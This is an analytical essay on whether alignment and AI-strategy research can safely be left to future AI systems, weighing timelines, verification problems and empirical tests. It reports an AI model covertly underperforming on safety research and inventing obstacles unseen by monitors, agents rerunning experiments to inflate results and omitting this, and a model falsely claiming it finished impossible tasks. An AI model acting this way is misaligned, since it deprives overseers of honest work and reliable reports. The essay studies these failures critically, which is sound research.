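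For example, help might fail to arrive because one company's intelligence explosion moves too fast for anyone outside to contribute. Few people would then have time to absorb a general theory of safe training. The theory team might do more good by preparing a short list of training methods to avoid, with reasons that the company's own staff could check in a day. If the list were worth 5 units in such a future and the theory 3, then at *p* = 80% the list would be worth about 1.04 after the discount, slightly more than the error-reporting test, and the theory would be worth 0.6, less than the test.

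Ord accepted that this was the technically correct approach, though he wasn't sure how much it would change the results. He thought it was easy enough to do within a project, since someone working on a late topic can imagine that no advanced AI advice will be available when the answer is needed. He found it harder to do when deciding which topics to work on.

Cotton-Barratt also asked whether effort would matter more in futures where AI help doesn't come in time, a question he thought was more central than the discount for expected help. He expects those futures to go significantly worse than the ones where help does come in time, but extra work doesn't necessarily do more good in a worse future. Another year of human research could be decisive if the outcome is finely balanced, but may change almost nothing if disaster is nearly certain without help. He saw considerations on both sides and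 said he was "actually pretty unsure" which futures people have more influence over.

His uncertainty could change the choice of project. At *p* = 80%, the value of work on the theory rises from 0.6 to about 1.2 units if the work does twice as much good in futures without AI help as the original estimate assumed, and falls to about 0.3 if it does half as much. An error of a factor of two in either direction would be hard to rule out, and it is enough to reverse the comparison with the error-reporting test if the test's value stays the same.

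People may also be able to change *p*. Suppose that solving a late question is worth 1,000 units, and that timely help would certainly solve it while nobody would solve it otherwise. Each percentage point added to *p* is then worth 10 units, more than three times the theory's undiscounted value. These assumptions are generous, and nobody knows how much work it takes to add a percentage point. Still, Cotton-Barratt thought that making timely help more likely might be an important kind of influence, and Ord strongly agreed. Ord added that the case for it is, if anything, easier to see if one treats the arrival of help as uncertain.

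One way to raise *p* would be to get AI companies to promise a definite amount of help. According to the notes for *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, an interview with an AI forecaster, no company has committed a particular fraction of its AI labour to alignment and security when the critical time comes. Another way is to build better research tools. One reader of the original essay went further and asked whether Forethought should drop strategy research and put all its effort into making sure the handover of strategy to AI goes well. The reader allowed that the two might not conflict much in practice, since strategy research could produce the training data for automating it.

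### Can anyone be more than 90% sure?

At *p* = 90% the discount is about tenfold, which Ord called quite strong, but he thought it hard to be that confident or more. Small changes in *p* have large effects at this end of the scale. Moving *p* from 90% to 97% cuts the share of value that present work keeps by nearly two-thirds, from 0.109 to 0.040, whereas moving it from 40% to 60% cuts the share by about a third, from 0.60 to 0.41.

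Ord gave several reasons why a large amount of AI analysis might not arrive before an issue becomes critical. People outside the AI companies might not have access to the best tools. They might need the analysis earlier than they had planned, because new ideas take time to spread. AI might also improve rapidly at engineering well before it does at conceptual and philosophical work. He granted that someone could be over 90% confident that the analysis would arrive in time for some issues, but not for many.

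Even if each of these failures is unlikely, their combined risk can matter. If help could fail in four independent ways, each with a 3% chance, the chance of avoiding all four would be about 89% (0.97⁴). But the failures probably aren't independent. A slow transition would give people more time to obtain tools, spread ideas and wait for the missing abilities, so it could remove several of Ord's worries at once.

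Cotton-Barratt doubted that 90% was so hard to reach. He argued that if something like a technological singularity occurs, it will bring enormous progress in many directions, and some of the things people eventually want to do will be far harder than others. By the time people can attempt the hardest projects, the easier ones may have become very easy, and he thought the chance that someone will have done them could be above 90%. His argument didn't assume that people would do every worthwhile thing as soon as it became possible.

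He compared the situation to people living before the industrial revolution, who might reasonably have predicted that humanity would have much more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. They would have been right, and governments used some of that capacity in time: the Outer Space Treaty came into force in 1967, two years before the first landing. But humanity had well over a century to build that capacity. In a fast intelligence explosion, useful AI help might arrive months before the problem it has to solve, and the analogy is little evidence about whether people would use their new capacity that quickly. It works best for things like dividing up galaxies, which people can't do until long after they have plenty of AI advice.

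Cotton-Barratt suspected that he and Ord disagreed because they had different starting points. He started from a default future in which AI boosts strategic research in time, and then considered departures from it, while Ord, he thought, gave that future less special status. Ord partly agreed. His essay *Broad Timelines* criticises people who pick one credible scenario and plan as if it were true, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

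Cotton-Barratt defended his default by arguing that current or near-term AI could already power tools for strategic thinking. He thinks these tools are obvious enough to build, and attract enough interest, that they will probably be coming into use before AI's most radical effects. He wouldn't bet everything on this future, but he wanted to work out what betting on it properly would look like and commit "a chunk of our portfolio" to it. That is much milder than a rule for excluding questions. Ord's arithmetic also gives early questions most of the effort when *p* is high and the topics are equally important.

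A single value of *p* for all alignment research would hide large differences. Cotton-Barratt has since argued that people should separately track experimental work, conceptual work and the direct work of making particular systems more aligned, because automating each requires different things. Someone might be 95% sure that AI will do most of the useful experimental work in time, but only 50% sure that it will do most of the useful conceptual work in time. An hour of experimental work today would then keep about 6% of its value, and an hour of conceptual work about half.

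## Can AI systems do the research on superintelligence in time?

Anyone who gives experimental work a 95% chance of automation and conceptual work only 50% needs a reason for the gap. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, gave one in his April 2025 essay on automating alignment research, where he argued that AI can most safely take over research whose quality people can check by experiment or formal proof. Many of the questions that people propose to defer can't be checked in either way.

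### Why hand over alignment research?

The reason to automate safety research is speed. If AI systems take over making AI more capable while safety research still depends on slow and scarce human researchers, they will probably run out of time. Carlsmith also wants people to slow AI development down, but he doubts that the world can manage a long pause.

He compares two routes to a safe superintelligence. People could do all the research themselves, or they could first build AI systems that safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts, and then have those systems help with the rest. He calls such a system an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). A safe superintelligence would qualify as an alignment MVP, so building an MVP can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence. If people could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could build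 an MVP too, and would then have help. But they might be able to build only the MVP unaided, in which case they could reach a safe superintelligence only by the second route.

An alignment MVP doesn't require a handoff, where people rely on AI to judge the research as well as do it. Humans could keep checking the work and step in when they see a problem.

Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take control from humanity could also do alignment research at the level of top experts. So he thinks someone will probably have AI capable enough to help with this research for at least some time before a takeover. This supports deferral only weakly, because that period could be a few weeks. Companies might not give the AI enough computing power, or might not do the tedious work of adapting it to the task. Alignment is a young field, so there may be too few examples of good research to train on. The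 AI systems might also be scheming (covertly pursuing their own aims), in which case they could sabotage the research or hold back their best work.

Even an AI system with no hidden aims could produce bad research if nobody can tell good research from bad. Developers improve a model at a task by scoring its attempts, training on the scores and fixing the problems they notice. They can't do much of this without a reliable way to score the work.

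### Which research can people check?

Some research aims to improve a single number, such as how accurately a model predicts text, and almost anyone can see whether the number went up. Ordinary science is harder to judge, because people have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. Still, scientists have a good record of settling disagreements about this with more experiments, and mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is correct. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is similar to ordinary science and mathematics, and expects people to evaluate it about as well as they evaluate physics or biology.

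He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, where people think, argue and reach a view but never get to see the answer. His examples include philosophy and futurism. Relativity was a conceptual advance, but it falls outside his definition because astronomers could test its predictions. In alignment, conceptual research includes working out how a system might become dangerous, defining terms precisely and judging whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe.

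Carlsmith's plan is to automate the experimental work first and use it to get better at judging the rest. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. For instance, two AI systems might argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. The researchers could also study the internal workings of models to find out when to trust them. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can reach an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that can't be tested, though he assumes that a safe superintelligence will need some.

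He admits that conceptual work may be no harder to automate than experiments. In 2025 he already found the best models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and philosophy doesn't require waiting for a laboratory.

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, are more pessimistic. They worry about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. There is no precise rule for deciding whether a photo contains a bus, but people get it right. They are less reliable at judging what an honesty test on one model implies about a more capable model, and every assessment of a new system's safety depends on judgements of that kind.

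Adding up the evidence is another such task. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten AI-written papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose they all rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong the papers tell us nothing. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, fifty times higher, even though no paper contains a mistake in its experiments. (The numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example without them.)

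Human research has the same weakness. The institute's researchers expect it to be worse with AI, partly because copies of one model share their blind spots. Training on human approval also tends to remove only the errors reviewers notice. In most sciences somebody eventually finds the mistake, but in alignment people might find it by deploying a misaligned system.

### Leike's case for optimism

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote in January 2026 that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". The main evidence in his *Alignment is not solved* (2026) comes from automated audits. An AI agent puts a model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that the model can prevent by harming people, and another AI judges the model's behaviour. Anthropic's models improved a good deal in these audits over six months of 2025, and its competitors' models improved too.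 Fairly simple changes to the training data cut one kind of harmful behaviour by AI agents to roughly zero.

Leike calls the audits a very imperfect measure, and says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what today's models produce. But his plan is almost pure deferral. He doesn't think his team has to align superintelligence directly. It needs to build a model that is as good at alignment research as the team is, and that the team trusts more than itself to do it well. Since alignment is the team's own field, it should be able to follow a human-level automated researcher's work. If humans could have worked out how to align superintelligence, he argues, that researcher can too.

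Leike acknowledges that the weak point is fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success. His team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks, made little progress, and doesn't really know why. To get around the problem, he suggests that researchers can turn parts of alignment into measurable targets, or write a detailed marking scheme and revise it whenever the AI finds a loophole. They can also let AI try a great many ideas, including ones a person with better research taste would skip, and then replicate the most interesting results. If humans still have to supply the taste, he says, exercising it takes up only a very small part of their working time today.

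The need for judgement limits how much AI can speed up research, even if judgement takes up little of a researcher's time. If it takes 10% and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the researcher gets at most ten times as much done. The case for deferral depends on a hundredfold increase, which would require judgement to take only 1%. Trying everything and filtering the results afterwards would help, but someone would still have to spend time filtering.

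### What people still have to check

How much checking remains depends on what people hand over. Geoffrey Irving of Resolution set out four possibilities with two colleagues in Irving, Korbak and Hilton's *Automation collapse* (2024):

1. People write the method for making AI safe, and AI fills in the details.
2. AI invents the method, and people judge it by testing the systems it produces.
3. AI invents the method, and people also check the reasoning behind it.
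4. People trust AI to know when it is right.

They leave full trust aside because it needs more capable AI than most plans for automated alignment start with. They mainly argue that judging AI's methods by tests alone saves less human work than it appears to. To be as confident in an AI-invented method as in a good human one, people need an argument that the tests would catch an unsafe system. Anyone who has that argument has in effect written their own safety method, with AI filling in the details, and that method needs as much scrutiny as any other human-written one.

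Alternatively, people could read and check the AI's reasoning, but this may be very hard. Irving, Korbak and Hilton advise deciding beforehand what will count as good evidence and who will check it. So although people can leave inventing safety methods to later AI systems, somebody has to work out why the tests are good enough before relying on them.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents proposed training methods for ten known alignment faults, and the results were scored on benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark kept out of the agents' optimisation, which is some evidence that the agents did more than game their scores. This doesn't establish that the benchmarks would expose a much more capable model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

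### AI's proofs of famous conjectures

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics, where results can be checked more reliably than in any other field. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the central open problems in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is NP-hard. This roughly means that no fast algorithm can do it unless a very widely held belief about computation is false. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

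Later that month OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Its models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, followed a day later. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents both versions. The result also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension.

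These results make it hard to argue that work on the theory of superintelligence must start now because deep mathematics takes humans decades. AI has solved problems that experts had been stuck on for decades, and the new construction for Unique Games suggests that it can do more than recombine familiar techniques. A team trying to prove that a training method is safe should expect AI to become very good at finding proofs, if it isn't already.

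But in both cases mathematicians had stated the conjecture precisely long before AI proved it. Alignment has few conjectures stated that precisely. Lean can confirm that a training method never produces "unsafe behaviour" as the theorem defines it, under the theorem's assumptions about data and training, but not that the definition covers manipulation, say, or that real training satisfies the assumptions. Both are conceptual questions in Carlsmith's sense, unless someone finds a way to test them.

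### Open-ended AI research

A measurable goal isn't always enough, as a test by Epoch AI shows. In Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had to invent a new way to post-train a model, or train it further after it has learned from a large body of text. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI system had seen that method.

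On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Epoch put the figure at 15% after correcting for how much Sol's method slowed training and leaving out tricks that broke the spirit of the task. The remaining gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Epoch's full report gives Fable 5 a score of 2%, which is no real improvement.

Both models also overstated what they had done. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better, and Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye point out that people would have to check all such work carefully, which removes much of the benefit of automating it. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training did better but still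 fell short of the original, so coming up with the idea isn't the only difficulty.

The agents that repaired known alignment faults had clear scores too, and they beat the human researchers. A likely reason is that reducing a familiar fault takes less invention than finding a new training technique. The alignment agents also competed against at most a day of human work, while Epoch's agents competed against a finished research paper.

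Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing time for experiments and full access to the web. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one agent's paper a 2 and the other's a 1, both clear rejections.

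The agents did all of the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had predicted how this would go had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents lacked judgement, however. They began with reasonable ideas, close to the authors' own, and dropped them after small, weak experiments. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5, and neither spent even half of its budget for model use. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

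The study is small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which may have made them more critical. But repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results, and the agents tended to drop their more marketable claims. So agents don't always oversell their results as they did in Epoch's test.

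These failures come from mid-2026 models, and the field has advanced since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. AI's value as an assistant is easier to see. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That 1.8-fold speed-up is a real gain for a researcher who already knows what to work on.

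### Strategy, philosophy and forecasting

There is much less evidence on the skills that most of the deferred questions need. One of the closer tests is Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), which tries AI models on Epoch AI's own work, from graphic design to planning research projects, and judges them by the standards Epoch would apply to its staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. This is a large improvement on an earlier attempt by one Epoch researcher to automate his own job, which failed on every task. However, the average covers such different kinds of work that it is weak evidence about planning in particular, and planning a project at Epoch is very different from deciding how governments should prepare for superintelligence.

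Epoch AI also tests models on a long board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, in which players build a deck of cards and then plan turn by turn for two to four hours. Early models played well below the expert standard and didn't improve with practice. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have played better than the median human on average, and occasionally as well as top players. Games are a weak guide to how well models would do at AI strategy, because games have fixed rules and a score that measures success, while people in policy disagree about what success would be.

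Forecasting seems easier to test because predictions can eventually be checked against events, though for questions about superintelligence this may happen too late to be useful. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI on sets of related events, where a good forecaster has to notice that several predictions could fail for the same reason. A model that did well on this test might be better at weighing the ten papers in the example above. Philosophy has no comparable way to check answers, so Carlsmith's impression that models beat most undergraduates is hard to turn into a measurement.

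Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that the alignment researchers it asked knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently. They also did not agree on what "good enough" would mean.

### A helper that underperforms without saying so

In November 2026 OpenAI reported a failure that bears directly on whether AI systems can be trusted to do safety research. According to its *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research.

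The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. In GPT-6 Astra, the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. Instead, the model did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

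The lost output alone would hardly matter to someone deferring a question. If an AI system does five-eighths as much safety work as it could, a hundredfold increase in research becomes about a sixtyfold one, and work done today still loses over 98% of its value. The invented obstacles are much more serious. If an AI system drops a promising approach and reports that the approach can't work, people may abandon it for good. More copies of the same model won't necessarily correct the mistake, because they may all drop the approach for the same reason.

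People who work on a question themselves have some protection, because they know roughly what progress should look like. If they defer the question, they may have few experts left who could notice that an answer is worse than it should be, and little time to find out. OpenAI could measure the gap because it had tasks with graded items and could describe the same work in two ways. Nobody can easily do that for a question like how humans and much more powerful agents should live together. The effect also slows safety research relative to capabilities research, although deferral was meant to help safety keep up.

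Leike's experience in 2025 is a reason to hope that GPT-6 Astra's behaviour may be easy to train away, as other faults have been. But developers had to notice those faults before they could fix them, and some incentives make faults harder to notice. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because doing so lowers their reward. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 was given impossible coding tasks and, 29% of the time, falsely said it had finished. Such false claims are easier to catch when the task is known to be impossible.

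### Which questions can wait?

Waiting for AI to do the research looks safest for mathematical problems that are already precisely stated. A theorist who spends five years on such a proof today runs a high risk that AI will later be able to do it in days. The case for waiting would weaken if AI kept failing on theorems from alignment theory while succeeding elsewhere in mathematics. In the meantime, the theorist could work on the definitions and assumptions, which have to be right for a proof to be useful.

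Most work on repairing faults that people can already measure can also wait, apart from repairs needed for models about to be released. Building better measures shouldn't wait. If training methods that did well on every benchmark began to fail once people used the models, that would be a strong reason to stop relying on benchmark scores.

For open-ended experiments, people can leave most of the engineering to AI but not yet the choice of direction. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and newer models. If the original authors started accepting the results for conceptual alignment papers as well as experimental ones, much more of the research could safely wait. A few acceptances from many attempts would be weaker evidence, since someone would still have to pick out the good results.

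Conceptual and strategic questions are the riskiest to defer, because people may not recognise a bad answer. Researchers could test how serious this problem is by planting errors in AI-written research and seeing whether experts notice. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes such a test, though its author thinks the design mostly doesn't work yet. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another uses AI to look for them. If the second team reliably found the errors, even when they lay in the overall conclusion, deferring these questions would be much less risky.

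None of this guarantees that today's researchers will answer conceptual questions well. Carlsmith worries about conceptual research done by AI because humans have a poor record of judging such work, and that concern applies equally to a theory a person writes this year. But starting early gives ideas time to become testable. Researchers were discussing deceptive AI systems in theory well before they had models capable enough to experiment on, and some of those ideas now guide the experiments.

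## Is a focus on superintelligence reasonable if it arrives soon, in a world like today's?

Starting early gives ideas time to become testable only if superintelligence is enough years away. Some people think it may not be, but still want to work on it because they expect it to arrive before AI has changed much else, which would leave hardly any earlier stage to prepare for.

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) calls this scenario a silent intelligence explosion. AI has only modest effects on the world, and governments and companies work much as they do today, until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement and people suddenly face superintelligent agents that may be beyond their control. Forethought thinks that if people knew this was coming, it would be especially important to prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps worth preparing a coordinated slowdown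 to gain more time. They could leave most other problems until superintelligent systems could help, provided those systems were aligned.

Many people plan for this scenario without having chosen it. They reason that AGI matters most, so they should concentrate on it and ignore smaller changes. Forethought calls this an "implicit bet" on something close to the silent path. AI might first speed up the whole economy, or change how people find information and make decisions, and either change would affect who holds power and what tools they have when AGI arrives. A team that writes emergency procedures for the three companies that lead AI today is relying on AGI arriving early, whether or not it has thought about dates. If AGI arrives in 2035, after a crash has bankrupted two of those companies and the US government has taken over the third, the procedures may be useless.

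### Two reasons to accept the bet

Forethought considers two beliefs that could justify the bet, alone or together. One is that progress towards AGI will be too fast, or too sudden, for other AI technologies to spread first. Forethought replies that today's AI systems already seem close to being able to power important changes. It adds that technologies seldom improve in huge jumps, so systems somewhat short of AGI should be capable enough to change a lot. Adoption takes time, but it can happen quickly once a technology is good enough.

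The reply about jumps doesn't rule out a silent explosion, because AI could pass through every intermediate level of ability in eight months. AI at each level might be able to transform medicine or government, but hospitals and ministries would barely have started using it before the next level arrived.

The other belief is that people working on AI risk have unusually high leverage on the silent path, meaning their work does more good if this scenario is the real one, because few others would be paying attention, the stakes would be extreme, and a world that resembles today's is easier to plan for. Forethought agrees that neglect could give early work more influence, but it sees extra leverage on other paths too, and thinks people are often badly placed to help on the silent one. A researcher outside the leading company, for instance, might learn of the explosion only when it was over. Forethought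 doesn't call the focus clearly wrong, but it worries that the silent path gets too much attention because people find it easier to picture than a world AI has already transformed.

An intelligence explosion in 2027 would attract more attention than the one Forethought described in 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentions that AI companies have agreed under the White House accords to establish safety standards. This attention is welcome, but with more people now working on the problem, neglect is a weaker reason to choose it.

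### When would the work do most good?

Mia Taylor and William MacAskill tried to quantify leverage in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compare scenarios in which AI might fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, by 2035 or by 2045. The 2027 scenario closely resembles the silent path. One of today's leading American companies automates AI research first, software improvements drive a rapid intelligence explosion, and few industries outside software have adopted much AI. By 2035, AI at least as good as the models of January 2026 has had a decade to spread, and China may lead. By 2045, China and the US are about equally likely to lead.

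Taylor and MacAskill set aside how likely each date is and ask what a person could achieve if it were the right one. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding AI takeover and *V* the value of the future if people do avoid it. If a future after takeover is worth nothing, the expected value of the future is *P* × *V*, and small improvements to either factor add

$$\Delta P\times V+P\times\Delta V$$

The first term is the benefit of reducing takeover risk, and the second is the benefit of improving futures without takeover, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. People who argue for concentrating on early arrival usually consider only Δ*P*. They point out that takeover risk is higher and fewer people are working on it. But cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth more if the future without takeover is better.

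To estimate *V*, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible one. They then multiply the probabilities of four conditions: that no group of fewer than 20 people gains control of almost everything; that humanity avoids other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics; that people with good enough values hold some power; and that these people avoid fixing their values too early and manage to trade with people whose values differ. Taylor's probabilities give 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21 for 2027 and 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.27 for 2035, so the 2035 future is about 30% more valuable. MacAskill's results are much lower, 0.044 and 0.068, largely because he thinks good enough values are much less likely to prevail, but his 2035 future is still about 50% more valuable than his 2027 one.

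The chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power barely changes between 2027 and 2035, because one danger falls as another rises. If the US gains a decisive lead over every other country, Taylor puts the risk of extreme concentration at 22% in 2027 and 10% in 2035, when a slower transition leaves more time to prevent a coup. But the chance that China gains such a lead rises from 10% to 30%, and she thinks extreme concentration would follow in about half of those cases. A reader who saw less difference between the two countries would find the later date more attractive.

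Both authors rate 2045 below 2035. Taylor gives it 0.14, although her four probabilities multiply to about 0.16, which is closer to her 2035 figure but still below it. They don't put much trust in any of these numbers. They had expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, and say that on a different day they might have ranked 2027 highest. They do stand by the need to count *V*.

### Why researchers and funders may disagree

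If the future is worth 30–50% more when superintelligence arrives in 2035 than when it arrives in 2027, a person should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if they can reduce takeover risk by at least 30–50% more in it. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that researchers who know the field and can start immediately meet this condition. In a short race, skilled people are scarcer than money, and there isn't time to train many more.

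Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027, because new organisations take years to build. More time also lets resources grow. The effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six. A slower intelligence explosion might also give funders a long period in which to pay for human-level AI researchers, whose numbers can grow far faster than those of human staff.

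Leverage still has to be multiplied by probability. In the example below, the later future is worth 1.4 times as much as the early one, which is roughly midway between the two estimates. All the other figures are invented. The researcher can reduce takeover risk twice as much if AI research is automated by 2027, and the funder twice as much if that happens by 2035.

| | Researcher, 2027 | Researcher, 2035 | Funder, 2027 | Funder, 2035 |
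|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Value of the future | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Leverage | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Expected benefit if 2027 is 25% likely and 2035 is 35% likely | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Expected benefit if 2027 is 50% likely and 2035 is 30% likely | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

If superintelligence has a 25% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 35% chance of arriving in 2035, the researcher has almost no reason to prefer preparing for either date. If the chances are 50% and 30%, preparing for 2027 is worth more than twice as much to her as preparing for 2035. The funder should still prepare for 2035 in that case, and should switch only if they think 2027 is at least 2.8 times as likely as 2035.

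Early arrival does not similarly strengthen the case for work on improving futures without takeover. Taylor and MacAskill tentatively advise people doing that work to concentrate on arrival dates around 2045, because the chance of avoiding takeover is probably higher then and the work matters only if takeover doesn't happen. The claim that superintelligence is close therefore gives a legal scholar little reason to prioritise designing institutions for humans and superintelligent agents to share.

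### Hedging and betting

How much weight to give 2027 is a separate question. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He recommends hedging by giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared if AI arrives early. This differs from betting on an early date, which means acting as though it were certain.

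Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society should hedge more. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging, though he can't see everything they do. His example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to have results should still choose it about half the time. A theorist risks finishing too late and also risks AI doing the same work first.

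When Ord wrote, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and is well known for forecasting early arrival, thought a wide range of dates was possible. He gave 2028 as the single most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he saw only a 27% chance that it would happen by then and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

Ord hadn't changed his median when he spoke to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in July 2026. He thought that AI improving itself probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, but he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He was content for individuals to specialise in one date, as long as they didn't all choose the same one.

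### The forecasts of November 2026

Four months after that interview, several forecasts moved much earlier. In August the AI Futures Project had reported only a slight change (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). At that point Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

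By 10 November, all the group's forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

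Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew a similar lesson from METR's assessment. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than half. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he warned against any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows or that fails if nothing decisive happens that year.

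The AI Futures Project and Cotra both relied heavily on METR's assessment, so if it is misleading, their forecasts will tend to be wrong together. Mowshowitz relies on it less, since he thought Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements about their own pace should have changed people's minds months earlier. Lorica notes that METR's estimate falls from 2 times to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

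A pseudonymous writer offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same one-off boost later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account. In April it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. If this explanation is right, Anthropic may keep up its faster pace, but there is less reason to expect further acceleration.

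### What pretraining loss adds

Later in November, OpenAI released a different kind of evidence, the pretraining losses of its models. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of learning from text, in which a model learns to predict what comes next. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026) published these losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* so that companies could develop shared safety standards from such data.

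*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

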